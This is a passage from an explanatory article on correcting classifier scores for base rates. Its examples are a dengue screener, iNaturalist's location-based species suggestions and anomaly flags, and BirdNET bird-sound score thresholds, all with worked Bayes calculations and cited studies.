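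The mismatch also affects the conclusions about base-rate neglect. Before the advice, participants chose dengue for about a quarter of the patients. The researchers see little neglect in this, because participants chose dengue less often than a cold. But a quarter is far too many for a disease with six local cases on a continent, and too few for trials in which a third of the patients have it. Likewise, when the balanced tool appeared to correct base-rate neglect, it moved answers towards the stated base rates and away from the mix of diseases in the trials.

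### Correcting a score for the training frequencies

If the unbalanced tool's scores are calibrated for its training data, a reviewer who knows the training frequencies can correct the scores instead of simply trusting or ignoring the tool. The correction uses Bayes's rule to replace the training frequencies with the base rates where the tool is used. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) derives the standard version.

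For a given set of symptoms, the score for each disease is proportional to

probability of these symptoms in that disease × the disease's training share

Dividing the score by the training share leaves a number that depends only on how well the symptoms fit the disease. Multiplying by the disease's share in the new population puts the right base rate back in. The results no longer add up to 100%, so the last step is to divide each by their total:

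corrected score = (score × new share / training share) / (total of the same quantity for all diseases)

Suppose the unbalanced tool gives a patient scores of 60% for dengue, 30% for influenza and 10% for a cold. The table shows these scores corrected for two populations. In the first, the three diseases are equally common. In the second, an invented clinic, 1% of patients have dengue, 39% have influenza and 60% have a cold.

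| | Dengue | Influenza | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's score | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Training share | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Score divided by training share | 0.67 | 6 | 2 |
| Corrected, diseases equally common | 8% | 69% | 23% |
| Corrected, invented clinic | 0.2% | 66% | 34% |

The tool ranked dengue first, even though the symptoms were evidence against it. Without symptom information, the tool's probability for dengue would have been 90%, and the symptoms lowered it to 60%.

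### Discounting a score that needs no discount

A plausibility check can also go wrong. A reviewer in the invented clinic might see the scores of 60%, 30% and 10%, remember that dengue is rare there, and multiply each score by the local share without dividing by the training share. After rescaling, the reviewer would get a 3.3% chance of dengue whatever data the tool learned from, although the correct answer depends heavily on those data.

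| Training data | Correct chance of dengue | Reviewer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% dengue, 5% influenza, 5% colds | 0.2% | 3.3% |
| Equal shares | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Same shares as the clinic | 60% | 3.3% |

The reviewer is right only if the tool learned from equal shares. With the unbalanced tool, the discount is too small because it doesn't correct for how far the training data inflated the score. In the last row, the reviewer counts the rarity of dengue twice, as in the webcap example, and dismisses a patient who probably has the disease.

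Participants could not have avoided these mistakes by reasoning more carefully, because the researchers withheld the training frequencies from them. Von Felten and colleagues suggest publishing "datasheets" that document how a dataset was put together. A datasheet that gave each category's training share would supply one of the numbers the correction needs, but the reviewer would also have to know whether someone had recalibrated the scores since training.

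The researchers also recommend balanced training data. Balancing would have helped their tool, but a tool trained on balanced data starts by giving dengue a one-in-three chance, which is still far too high for Europe. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested balancing on ten clinical datasets covering more than 600,000 patients. It compared models trained on the original data with models trained on data whose two classes were made equal by duplicating rare cases, discarding common ones or generating artificial rare ones. Balancing generally did not make the models better at ranking patients by risk, and it usually made the predicted risks less accurate.

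In one of the datasets, 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes. Raising that share to 50% multiplies the odds of diabetes by 24. When Andersen and colleagues did this for one type of model by duplicating cases, its predictions overstated the odds about 26-fold, close to what the change in training frequencies would produce. They recommend training on the original data and lowering the decision threshold if the model misses too many cases. However, they tested only equal shares of people with and without the disease, and milder balancing might do less damage.

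### When the correction works

The correction assumes that the scores are calibrated for the training frequencies. If a score of 60% corresponded to a 40% chance even among patients like those in the training data, the corrected scores for the new population would be wrong too.

It also assumes that each disease produces the same pattern of symptoms in both populations, even if the share of patients with dengue differs. This assumption could fail if the training data came from hospital patients and the tool is used by people at home in the first days of illness. The scores would then be inaccurate measures of how well the symptoms fit each disease, and changing the base rates would not correct them.

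A research tool for choosing antibiotics provides a test on real patients. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) used 7.5 million results from four US medical centres to build models that predict whether an infection will resist a particular antibiotic. They note that the resistance rate in the training data is "baked into every calibrated output", so users at another hospital can enter their local rate, and the tool replaces the odds from the training data with the local odds.

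The researchers tested this by training models on three of the centres and applying them to the fourth. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and what happened. In five comparisons, the new centre's resistance rate differed from the training rate by at least three percentage points. The correction reduced the error in four of them, and the average fell from 6.1 to 3.7 percentage points. In a simulation with a local resistance rate of 40%, it reduced the typical error from 20 points to 6. Only the number of resistant cases changed in the simulation, so the second assumption was certain to hold, which may be why the improvement was larger than between real hospitals. Both tests also used the true local rate, which a hospital would have to estimate.

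### Estimating the new shares

The most direct way to estimate the new shares is to diagnose a sample of local patients by other means. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) uses such a pilot sample to shift all the scores by the same amount on a log-odds scale, so that their average matches the share of patients in the sample who had the outcome. This requires waiting for the outcomes, which can take years if the model predicts something like survival.

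Other methods need only the classifier's scores for the new patients. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) describes an older procedure by Saerens and colleagues. It starts with a guess at each disease's share of the new patients, usually its share in the training data, and uses that guess to correct every patient's scores. The average corrected score for each disease becomes the next guess, and the procedure repeats until the guesses stop changing.

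Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative that first counts the labels the classifier is most confident about, then works through the less certain cases, updating the estimated shares after each one. In a test on everyday photographs with extreme changes in the shares, its error was about 10% lower than that of the older procedure. Calibrating the scores first with the best technique reduced the error of both methods by about 94%.

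Even a good estimate of the shares may not help with rare categories. When Zhang and colleagues used the estimated shares to correct individual labels under the most extreme changes, overall accuracy rose slightly, but average sensitivity across the categories fell a lot. The corrected classifier made fewer false reports of rare categories but missed more true cases. An automatic correction can therefore increase missed cases, just as a human plausibility check can, although lowering the decision threshold for a dangerous disease can recover some of them.

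These methods can also fail badly when the appearance of a category changes. Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, trained small networks to recognise dividing cells in images of breast tumours from two scanners, then tested them on images from a third. On one new scanner, a network labelled only 21% of the cells as dividing, when the true share was 35%. The scanner caused the difference, but the estimation methods attributed it to a change in how common dividing cells were and put their share at 4% to 9%. Correcting the network's output with these estimates made it even less likely to label a cell as dividing. Across the three scanners, its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision, was between 0.52 and 0.55 with these methods, compared with about 0.72 without correction.

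Gao and colleagues got better results by running a larger, slower model on a few images from the new scanner and shifting the small network's scores to agree with it. This raised the F1 score to 0.76 and still worked when they changed the share of dividing cells, but it depends on the larger model working well on the new scanner's images.

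## Wildlife photographs: checking a species name against its location

The dengue screener needed one set of base rates for a whole clinic, but a wildlife photograph usually comes with a location, so software can use a different base rate for each picture. iNaturalist, a website and app for recording wild plants and animals, does this when it suggests names for a user's photograph. The user can accept a suggestion or choose another name, and other users then confirm or correct it. Once they agree on a species, the site can label the record "Research Grade".

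Two models produce the suggestions. An image classifier scores how well each species fits the photograph, and the Geomodel, which iNaturalist introduced in 2023, estimates which species occur at the location. The Geomodel learns only from users' records and an elevation map. The January 2026 versions cover 112,613 taxa, most of them species, according to loarie (2026), in *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa*. (The name is the username of iNaturalist's Scott Loarie.)

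iNaturalist uses the Geomodel's estimates in two ways. It weights each image score by the estimate for that place, which moves unlikely species down the list. It also sets a cut-off for each species, labels the areas above it "expected nearby", and by default hides the species elsewhere. iNaturalist's *What does "Expected Nearby" mean?* describes one exception: if no similar-looking species is expected nearby, the app displays similar-looking species from anywhere.

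Strong image evidence can overcome the weighting but not the filter. The filter is like the blunt rule in the mushroom example, except that users don't see the species it has rejected unless they ask to see those not expected nearby.

### Combining the image with the place

Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019), in *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, derived the rule for combining the two models. Write p(species | image) for the probability of a species given the image, and ∝ for "is proportional to". Bayes's rule gives

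p(species | image, place) ∝ p(image, place | species) × p(species)

The next step assumes that image and place are independent given the species. In other words, once we know the species, the photograph reveals nothing more about where someone took it. The joint probability then splits in two:

p(image, place | species) = p(image | species) × p(place | species)

By Bayes's rule again, p(image | species) is proportional to p(species | image) / p(species), and the same holds for place. Substituting both brings in two divisions by p(species), one of which cancels the multiplication in the first line:

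p(species | image, place) ∝ p(species | image) × p(species | place) / p(species)

The image score and the local estimate both reflect how common the species is overall, so multiplying them counts that twice. Dividing by p(species) removes one of the two counts. Mac Aodha and colleagues drop the division by assuming that all species are equally common overall. *Spatial Implicit Neural Representations for Global-Scale Species Mapping* (Cole, Van Horn and colleagues, 2023), co-written by iNaturalist staff, also weights the image scores by the location estimates without dividing.

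The omission can change the answer. The European toad and the spiny toad look alike but mostly live in different parts of Europe. Suppose a classifier was trained on 1,000 photographs of European toads and 100 of spiny toads, and now scores a photograph from a place where spiny toads are slightly more common. The p(species) to divide by is each species' share of the training photographs, as in the dengue screener correction.

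| | European toad | Spiny toad |
|---|---|---|
| Image score | 80% | 20% |
| Share of toad photographs from this place | 40% | 60% |
| Combined without the division | 73% | 27% |
| Training share | 91% | 9% |
| Combined with the division | 21% | 79% |

Without the division, the classifier names the wrong toad because it favours the species that appeared more often in its training data. This bias most harms the identification of species that are rare overall but common locally.

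The toads are close to the worst case for iNaturalist. It trains on at most 1,000 photographs of any species and adds a species only when it has around 100, according to iNaturalist's *Some thoughts on ML accuracy*. The most photographed species therefore have only about ten times as many training photographs as the rarest. Without the 1,000-photograph limit, the western honey bee, with more than 400,000 records, would outnumber the rarest species by thousands to one.

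The independence assumption also fails sometimes. Mac Aodha and colleagues acknowledge that a photograph's background can contain information about the location. Suppose a classifier has learned that one species of gull usually appears in front of the sea. A sea background raises that gull's score, and the coastal location then raises it again, although both reflect the fact that the photograph was taken by the sea.

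The rule is also hard to apply because it needs the share of photographs from a place that show each species, whereas Cole and colleagues' model estimates how likely each species is to be present. A lake may have both mallards and a rare duck, but nearly all the duck photographs from it will show mallards. A commenter on the Geomodel's announcement similarly said that the probability of someone recording a species in a place differs from the probability that it occurs there. Loarie agreed that modelling the two separately would be a good direction for future work.

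For these reasons, the combined scores are more useful for ranking species than as probabilities. The ranking already takes location into account, so a user who becomes more confident in the top suggestion after learning that the species lives nearby has counted the location twice.

### How much location helps

In its 2023 evaluation, iNaturalist found that the image classifier's first suggestion was right for 75% of photographs. Weighting the classifier's scores by counts of earlier records on a coarse grid raised this to 83%. Using the Geomodel instead raised it to 87%, which removed about half of the original errors.

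However, the default filter left out the correct species for six photographs in 100. One user asked whether people could tell when this had happened to their photograph. Loarie listed possible causes, such as gaps in the training data, but gave no way to recognise these cases.

In March 2024, iNaturalist reported that the average accuracy of its models was staying about the same as they gained about 1,000 taxa a month. It had tested them on 1,000 Research Grade records from each of several groups. Adding location improved accuracy by as much as 20% for some groups. The models performed better in North America and Europe than in South America and Africa, which have fewer training photographs.

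The 2024 test counted a suggestion as correct if it matched the name that users had agreed on. But those users may have seen the same suggestions or consulted similar maps, so part of the measured accuracy could come from the system's influence on them.

Location helps only when the frequency of categories varies from place to place. Mac Aodha and colleagues raised accuracy from 60% to 73% on one set of iNaturalist photographs by adding place and date. Location raised accuracy only from 50.2% to 50.7% on photographs of 100 everyday categories, such as bands and iPods.

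Cole and colleagues also compared weighting species by location with ruling them out. Their location model, which only weights the scores, raised accuracy by about 5 to 7 percentage points in its best versions. A simpler method divided the world into hexagons and ruled out every species without a record in the photograph's hexagon. With hexagons of about 600,000 square kilometres, this raised accuracy by 4.1 points. With hexagons of about 12,000 square kilometres, it was 0.9 points less accurate than ignoring location. Small hexagons are more precise, but many have no record of a species that lives there, so the method rules that species out however well it fits the photograph.

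### What the oddest records turned out to be

iNaturalist also tested how well an unlikely location reveals a wrong name. It used the Geomodel to rank 2.1 million dragonfly records by how unusual their locations were, and sent the top 223, about one in 10,000, to the dragonfly expert Dennis Paulson. A fly expert helped with a similar test on hoverflies.

| | Dragonflies | Hoverflies |
|---|---|---|
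| Records ranked | 2.1 million | 500,000 |
| Most unusual records checked | 223 | 365 |
| Misidentified | 197 (88%) | 267 (73%) |
| Remaining records | 26 (12%) | 98 (27%) |

If all the remaining records are correct, rejecting everything on both lists would remove 464 errors and 124 correct records, or about one correct record for every four errors. Rejecting only the dragonfly list would remove one correct record for every seven or eight errors.

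Some of the lost records would have been unusually valuable. Paulson's 26 included a slaty skimmer in Colorado that extended the species' known range. Others were unusual only by the model's estimate, such as a highland meadowhawk from Haiti, where iNaturalist has few records. If a site rejected all such records, its data could never show that a species had spread or that the map of its range was wrong.

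The 88% error rate among the odd records is evidence that the check works only if it is higher than the error rate in a random sample of dragonfly records. The nearest available figure comes from iNaturalist (2024), which asked experienced users to re-identify 10,000 randomly chosen records of all kinds and found that 95% of the Research Grade ones were correct. The rate was lower for some groups, such as 81% for common European fungi. One participant argued that 95% was an overestimate, partly because the sampled records had received more scrutiny than usual.

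If 5% of dragonfly records are wrong, the odds of an error are 5 to 95 for a random record. They are 197 to 26 for a record with one of the oddest locations, which gives an extremely odd location a likelihood ratio of about 144 in favour of an error. The ratio for hoverflies is about 52, so an odd location is strong evidence of a mistake in both groups. The hoverfly ratio may be lower because that test went further down the ranking, to about seven records in 10,000.

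But such evidence is rarely available. If 5% of the 2.1 million dragonfly records are wrong, there are 105,000 errors, and the check found 197 of them, or about one in 530. Even if only 1% are wrong, it found about one in 107. A longer list would catch more errors but would probably also flag more correct records. No list based on location can catch the error when someone mistakes a dragonfly for another species that lives in the same place.

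### Sending odd records to reviewers

In October 2024, iNaturalist released the check to its users in a tool that staff had been calling the "Anomaly Detector". iNaturalist's *Using the Geomodel to Highlight Unusual Observations* explains how it works. Reviewers can sort records by how unusual their locations are and show only those outside the area where the species is expected. The tool does not delete or rename anything. A reviewer who finds a misidentification adds a correct name, or a broader one such as the family. If the location looks wrong, the reviewer asks the observer to check it and votes that it is inaccurate.

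Sending an unusual record to a reviewer is better than rejecting it automatically, because a false alarm takes only a little of the reviewer's time, while a wrong rejection can lose a discovery. iNaturalist says that most of the records its tool for finding unusual sightings brings up are errors, but it hopes the tool will eventually give early warning of invasive species. Its example is the Joro spider, an Asian species that is spreading across the southeastern United States. The tool ranked a record in Oklahoma as the most unusual, followed by two in Boston, where the spider's arrival had been in the news.

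The default filter makes newly arrived species harder to detect early. Someone who photographs the first Joro spider in a city may not see its name among the suggestions if a similar-looking spider is expected there. The record would then have the local spider's name, so the tool would not flag it as unusual.

The share of flagged records that are errors varies greatly from place to place. One commenter looked at the 20 most unusual records in Alaska and judged 18 to be likely errors. A user in the 2025 forum thread *CV suggestions have gotten much, much worse at San Jacinto Mountain* estimated that about 90% of the flags on endemic species on South Africa's Cape Peninsula were false alarms. A reviewer can therefore reasonably suspect a flagged record in Alaska, but has little reason to doubt an endemic plant on the Cape just because it was flagged.

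Reviewers therefore need some evidence besides the flag. One experienced user commented on the iNaturalist post that rejecting a name just because it is unlikely under the Geomodel is no more responsible than accepting the classifier's suggestions uncritically. Users disagreed about what to do when a reviewer knows only that a name is wrong. Some worried that replacing it with a broad name would hide the record from specialists, and one pointed to about 80,000 African plant records that nobody had identified even to family. Others replied that a wrong species name doesn't bring a record to the right specialist either.

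### When the map is wrong

The Cape's false alarms come partly from the size of the map's hexagons, which are about 50 kilometres across. Another commenter on the same post examined *Serruria cyanoides*, a threatened shrub with 110 records in one hexagon and ten in a neighbouring one. The Geomodel predicted the shrub in only one of the two, so the tool flagged correctly identified plants in the other. The commenter expected at least 10–20% of Cape plant species to fit inside a single hexagon and have similar problems. Plants with very small ranges are often the ones conservationists most want to track.

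The Geomodel can also miss a well-documented population. iNaturalist admits that the tool flags Italian cave salamanders in Germany, although the population there has more than 60 records.

In poorly sampled regions, the Geomodel predicts some species where they don't occur and misses others where they do. Cole and colleagues report that its training records come disproportionately from North America, Europe and New Zealand. Soon after the 2023 launch, a user pointed out that the model predicted two South American owls in Antarctica. Loarie explained that Antarctica had few records and that a stricter cut-off would have excluded the prediction. He also suggested letting users report where a species does not occur, since iNaturalist's data contain only sightings.

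Some base rates are accurate for only part of the year. One user found that the Geomodel listed migratory species as expected nearby three or four months before they would arrive. Mac Aodha and colleagues' earlier model did use the date, but this raised accuracy on the iNaturalist photographs by only about 0.3 points. That figure is an average, so the benefit for migratory species could be larger.

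Making the map more accurate may not improve the suggestions. In 2023, a botanist asked why the Geomodel predicted a South African protea in California, and Loarie explained that its training data include garden plants. That prediction is a mistake on a conservation map, but it may be right for suggesting names, because people in California do photograph proteas in gardens. The relevant base rate is how often users photograph a species at a place, whether or not it grows wild there. Cole and colleagues compared 12 versions of their model and found only a weak correlation (0.39) between how well a version matched expert range maps and how much it helped the image classifier.

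iNaturalist encountered this problem in 2025, when it began training the Geomodel with Cole and colleagues' method. Its announcement, quoted in *CV suggestions have gotten much, much worse at San Jacinto Mountain*, said the new method was better at mapping and would, staff believed, catch up as an aid to image classification. Users soon reported that it hid plants where they were known to grow. On San Jacinto Mountain in California, the filter ruled out pinedrops, a distinctive plant with many records there. The image classifier still recognised it, and put it first when a user asked for species not expected nearby. Staff promised an investigation. According to a user in a 2026 thread, *Geomodel Hexagons Still Lacking Basic Error Checking*, iNaturalist went back to the earlier method from version 2.24.

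That did not solve the problem either. The 2026 thread begins with two similar bush mallows in Sequoia National Park. The park has many records of *Malacothamnus fremontii* and none of *Malacothamnus orbiculatus*, but iNaturalist suggested *M. orbiculatus* and hid *M. fremontii*. According to the user who described the change of method, the likely reason was that the Geomodel used a single elevation for each hexagon, measured at its centre. The centre was at about 3,000 metres, and the plants grew near the edge at about 1,000 metres.

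The user who started the thread proposed that iNaturalist treat a species as expected in any hexagon with enough records of it. The user who had explained the error objected that this could rank a lowland species above the correct highland one elsewhere in the hexagon, and that iNaturalist had not published the figures needed to tell whether accuracy would rise overall. Another user warned that one misidentified record could make a species "expected" and cause more misidentifications, and suggested a minimum of perhaps five or ten records. The old grid had this weakness. iNaturalist's 2023 announcement shows the Mexican treehopper marked in southern Brazil, probably because of a single misidentified record.

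Another user made what seems the strongest argument for the change, that an extra species on the list does harm only if it also resembles the photograph. Adding mountain goats to a stretch of coast by mistake would rarely mislead anyone, but wrongly removing mallards would cause many errors. People who know the local species can find a missing name themselves, but as *Geomodel Hexagons Still Lacking Basic Error Checking* notes, travellers often depend on the suggestions.

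### Maps that confirm themselves

A minimum number of records protects the map against isolated mistakes, but not against many people making the same mistake. Suppose 90% of the frogs in a valley belong to one species and 10% to another, and nobody can tell them apart in photographs. The image scores are tied, so the location estimate determines every identification, and all the frogs are given the common species' name. A map trained on these records would put the rare species' share at zero. The suggestions would also match the records every time, even though one name in ten was wrong.

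People can create the same loop without a classifier. In the view of one commenter on the 2023 announcement, nobody can reliably tell California's three species of *Pseudacris* treefrog apart by appearance, yet nearly all the identifications on iNaturalist match a published range map. If identifiers are taking the names from the map, the records don't confirm the map, however many there are. The Geomodel then learns the map's boundaries from those records and passes them on to new users.

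An iNaturalist user argues in *The problems with justifying IDs in regionally contiguous species* that justifying an identification by range data alone is "question-begging" unless the identifier can support the range with a different kind of data.

DNA from a sample of the frogs could show whether the boundary is real. If it is, location would be good evidence of which species an untested frog belongs to.

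The tool for finding odd records cannot detect these errors, because a name taken from the map always fits it. In the Sequoia case, the thread's author warned of a similar loop, in which users accept the only plausible bush mallow on the list and their records then add to the evidence for suggesting it. Reviewers who know both plants can break the loop by correcting the names. Where the species look different, experts could also reveal the loop by identifying a random sample of photographs without seeing the locations.

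### Penalties instead of exclusions

Recent work suggests ways to use location without ruling species out. In *Investigating Different Geo Priors for Image Classification*, Zhu, Lange and Hamilton (2025) studied how to weight species that the location model doesn't cover. Their image classifier could identify about 55,300 species, of which 10,500 had no location estimate. The usual method gave those species a weight of 1 and every other species a weight below 1, which unintentionally favoured the species without estimates. They report that giving those species a weight of 0.02 instead raised accuracy by 2.4%. Changes to the location model itself added only 0.1%.

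Erten, Gustineli and Cheung (2026), in *Multi-Scale ViT Inference with Habitat-Fit Priors and kNN Retrieval*, used habitat as well as location. Their system came third in a 2026 competition to name every plant in photographs of small plots, each half a metre square. It multiplies a species' image score by two numbers:

- The geographic fit depends on how many training records of the species lie within 250 kilometres of the region's centre. It is 1 for 40 or more records, 0.55 for 20 and 0.10 for none.
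- The altitude fit is 1 for species that usually grow at about the region's altitude, and falls to 0.10 for those that usually grow much higher or lower.

A species with no nearby records and the wrong altitude keeps 1% of its score, so it can still rank first if the image evidence is strong enough. But the system completely excludes about 3,000 of the 7,806 species because their records centre outside France, Spain, Italy and Switzerland.

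When Erten and colleagues removed the penalties and the exclusion, the F1 score fell from 0.445 to 0.404, the largest drop from removing any component. Because they removed both together, the test does not show how much the penalties alone contributed. The method could also reinforce its own errors, because it estimates each region's centre from the ranges of the plants it most often predicts there, then uses that centre to adjust the predictions. If the image classifier consistently mistook local plants for species from farther south, the estimated centre would move south too, and the system would penalise the wrong species less.

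## Bird-sound recognition: why one score means different things for different species

People choose what to photograph for iNaturalist, but a sound recorder in a forest picks up every sound within range, including hours of wind and insects. Ecologists leave recorders running for weeks and use software to find the bird sounds. BirdNET, a widely used program developed by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology and Chemnitz University of Technology, can recognise more than 6,000 species.

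BirdNET divides a recording into three-second segments. For each segment, it gives every species on a list a score between 0 and 1. Several species may call at once, so the scores don't have to add up to one. BirdNET reports a detection when a species' score passes the score threshold, a minimum that the user sets.

A higher score means the species is more likely to be present, but the score is not the probability that it is. Symes, Sugai and colleagues (2024) warn in *Acoustic analysis with BirdNET and (almost) no coding* that some species may be correctly identified at 0.25, while others are rarely identified correctly below 0.99. *Guidelines for appropriate use of BirdNET scores and other detector outputs* (2024) describes the scores as unitless numbers that generally rise with accuracy, but how they rise differs by species.

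The score also depends on the user's settings. According to BirdNET's *Sensitivity* page, raising the sensitivity setting shifts the function that produces the scores, so all of them go up. The chance that the recording contains a particular bird does not change.

### Turning a score into a probability

Symes and colleagues describe how to find out what the scores mean for one species in one set of recordings:

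1. Run BirdNET and export a random sample of the species' detections, covering a range of scores.
2. Listen to each clip and mark it 1 if the species is there and 0 if it is not. Doubtful clips count as 0.
3. Fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of a correct detection at each score.
4. Choose the probability wanted and read off the score at which the curve reaches it.

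The curve is a straight line when written in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of being correct = intercept + slope × score

Solving this for the score gives the threshold for a wanted probability p:

score threshold = (log(p / (1 − p)) − intercept) / slope

Symes and colleagues used 200 clips that BirdNET had labelled as Canada geese to estimate that a detection needed a score of 0.72 to have a 90% chance of being correct. The clips were recorded on one day at eight spots near the Cornell Lab.

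Detections above that score are more likely to be correct than those exactly at it, so the precision of the whole group is higher than 90%. The BirdNET team's function for calculating thresholds lets users aim for either a probability at the threshold or a precision for everything above it. Aiming for 90% precision gives a lower threshold than aiming for 90% probability, so it keeps more detections.

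In an invented example, wrens call in 20% of the audio segments recorded in a forest, a rare warbler calls in about one in 220, and BirdNET recognises both equally well.

| | Wren | Warbler |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −5.6 | −9.6 |
| Slope | 10 | 10 |
| Log-odds at a score of 0.8 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| Chance of being correct at 0.8 | 92% | 17% |
| Chance of being correct at 1 | 99% | 60% |
| Score threshold for 90% | 0.78 | 1.18 |

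No score can reach 1.18, so no warbler detection is 90% likely to be correct on its score alone. Symes and colleagues mention that the formula can return impossible thresholds like this one when no score gives the desired probability.

### Why a threshold can fail at another site

The two curves differ only in their intercepts, and the base rates account for the whole difference. In logarithms, Bayes's rule turns into a sum:

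log-odds after = log-odds before + log of the likelihood ratio

A score of 0.8 has a likelihood ratio of 44 for both birds. Before the score is taken into account, the odds are 1 to 4 for the wren and about 1 to 218 for the warbler. The natural logarithms of these odds differ by 4, and so do the intercepts. A fitted intercept therefore includes the base rate of the place where the clips came from.

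Anyone who uses the curve elsewhere should replace that base rate, as in the correction for the dengue screener:

new intercept = old intercept + log(new odds / old odds)

Suppose wrens call in only 5% of segments in a second forest. The odds of a wren call before seeing the score fall from 1/4 to 1/19, which lowers the intercept to about −7.2. A detection with a score of 0.8 now has a 70% chance of being correct, down from 92%. At the old threshold of 0.78, the chance is 65%, and the threshold for a 90% chance rises to 0.94.

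Real curves vary with how often a species calls, but also with other factors. In *Beyond Discrimination*, Sajja, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2026) fitted curves for 1,147 species in a worldwide collection of recordings, using Google's bird-sound classifier Perch. The number of training recordings per species explained 17% of the variation in the curves. Adding the recording site and the share of segments with calls raised this to 35%.

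The adjustment assumes that only the base rate differs between the two sites. Navine, Denton and colleagues (2024), in *All Thresholds Barred*, tested this assumption on 17.5 hours of recordings from five sites on the island of Hawaiʻi, using a classifier built on Perch. They checked a sample of clips from all the sites together, then used two methods to estimate how often each species called at each site. In the first, they assumed that a given score means the same probability everywhere, as people do when they reuse a threshold. In the second, they assumed that only the base rate differs, and looked for the share of calls that best reproduced each site's mix of scores.

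| Bird and site | Segments with calls | Estimate if scores mean the same everywhere | Estimate under the adjustment's assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ʻAmakihi, Puʻu Lāʻau | 75% | 64% | 99% |
| ʻAmakihi, Hakalau | 24% | 20% | 4% |
| ʻAmakihi, Mauna Kea | 0% | 26% | 0% |
| Hawaiian petrel, Mauna Kea | 19% | 7% | 97% |
| Hawaiian petrel, Puʻu Lāʻau | 0% | 2% | 19% |

The first method reported ʻamakihi, a native songbird, in a quarter of the segments from a mountain where there were none. The second correctly reported none there, but made large errors elsewhere. At Puʻu Lāʻau, where fewer other birds drown them out, ʻamakihi calls scored higher than average, which led the second method to overestimate how many calls there were. Listening to 200 clips from Puʻu Lāʻau itself gave an estimate of 77%, close to the true 75%.

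Sethi, Bick and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale avian vocalization detection delivers reliable global biodiversity insights*, found even greater differences between countries. They ran BirdNET on 152,376 hours of recordings from Norway, Taiwan, Costa Rica and Brazil, and experts listened to 50 detections of each species in each country. Detections of common sandpipers and Eurasian woodcocks were 100% correct in Norway, but only 7% and 0% correct in Taiwan. For five other species that occurred in two of the countries, BirdNET's accuracy was similar in both. Sethi and colleagues suggest that dialects, microphones, background noise and differences between the experts may explain the results. If the two birds call less often at the Taiwanese sites, the lower base rate would also contribute.

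A local check can be short. In *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025), Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues tested Perch and three other classifiers on eight sets of recordings. They left out BirdNET because its training data overlapped with the test recordings. The average gap between Perch's scores and the observed frequencies ranged from 1.4 to 22.5 percentage points across the sets. Fitting a curve for each species to the first ten minutes of each set improved calibration in nearly every case.

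### How much thresholds for each species help

The most detailed comparison of thresholds is *Aggregated time-series features boost species-specific differentiation of true and false positives* (Singer, Hagge and colleagues, 2024). It used 5,760 hours of sound recorded over one breeding season at 60 sites in the beech forest of Hainich National Park, Germany. An ornithologist listened to up to 225 BirdNET detections per species and confirmed at least one detection for 61 species. Nearly all the checked blackbird and chaffinch detections were correct, whatever their scores. For the grey-headed woodpecker, the few correct detections had scores close to the maximum.

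The researchers then counted the species for which each kind of threshold reached at least 90% precision.

| Kind of threshold | Species with at least 90% precision |
|---|---|
| 0.1 for every species | 10% |
| 0.5 for every species | 26% |
| 0.9 for every species | 48% |
| Set by species, one split on the score | 31% |
| Set by species, logistic curve | 56% |
| Set by species, with other detections nearby in time | 70% |

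The comparison of 70% with 31% exaggerates the value of the extra context. The method behind the 31% splits each species' clips at the score that best separates correct from incorrect detections, which may not be high enough for 90% precision. That is probably why it did worse than a threshold of 0.9 for every species. The logistic curve, which also uses only the score, reached 56%, although it gave no threshold for 31% of the species. The 70% may also be too high, because Singer and colleagues chose each rule from more than 14,000 candidates by its performance on the same clips they used to measure precision.

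Setting a separate threshold for each species can also make recorder surveys agree with surveys by people. *A post-processing framework for assessing BirdNET identification accuracy and community composition* used a statistical model to set these thresholds, then compared the results with observers' counts at the same places in northeastern Vermont. The two methods found similar sets of species.

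BirdNET also misses many calls. *A global assessment of BirdNET performance* (Funosas, Sebastián-González and colleagues, 2026) compared BirdNET's detections with experts' annotations of 4,224 one-minute recordings from 67 sites. Precision was between 57% and 71% on every continent, but sensitivity ranged from 24% to 52%. Raising the threshold would increase precision, but BirdNET would miss even more calls.

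The best threshold in that study varied widely by species and by the purpose of the survey. A summary for the British Ornithologists' Union recommends thresholds of 0.1 to 0.3 for finding as many calls as possible and about 0.5 for listing the species at a site. These are starting points for a whole bird community. According to the summary, the results for individual species come mostly from common ones.

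### Too few detections to fit a curve

Rare species most need their own curves, but they provide the fewest correct detections for fitting those curves. If a warbler's sample contains only three correct clips and they happen to have low scores, the fitted curve slopes downwards, which would mean that a higher score makes the warbler less likely.

Sajja and colleagues fitted curves to recordings from the northeastern United States, where 26% of the species had fewer than 20 segments with calls. The curves for some rare species sloped downwards, which reversed the ranking of those species' detections. Averaged over species, the chance that a segment with the species scored higher than one without it fell from 93% to 83%.

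One remedy is to share information between species. Sajja and colleagues averaged the slopes and intercepts from the worldwide collection and used the same curve for every species. This avoids downward slopes, but it also gives the rare warbler an average bird's intercept, so its detections will seem more reliable than they are. They therefore combined the result with an estimate of how likely the species is at that place and time of year:

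combined odds = odds from the sound × odds from the place / the species' overall odds

As with photographs, the division prevents a species' overall rarity from counting twice. With BirdNET, the shared curve reduced the average calibration error from 28 to 23 percentage points in eastern Australia and from 17 to 8 in the northeastern United States. Adding the location reduced the error to 4 and 3 points, respectively. In Australia, though, the share of segments with birds in which BirdNET's top-scoring species was correct fell from 67% to 60%.

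Another remedy is to listen to every detection instead of using the curve. *Guidelines for appropriate use of BirdNET scores and other detector outputs* recommends either converting scores to probabilities or reviewing detections down to a chosen score. Reviewing is often practical for rare species because they have few detections. Sethi and colleagues left out every species with 50 detections or fewer, which removed 243 of the 379 species that BirdNET had named with scores above 0.8. Those 243 species had fewer than 2,900 detections in total, which an expert could have heard in about 20 to 30 hours at the team's pace of 50 clips in 20 to 30 minutes.

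### When repeated detections are evidence

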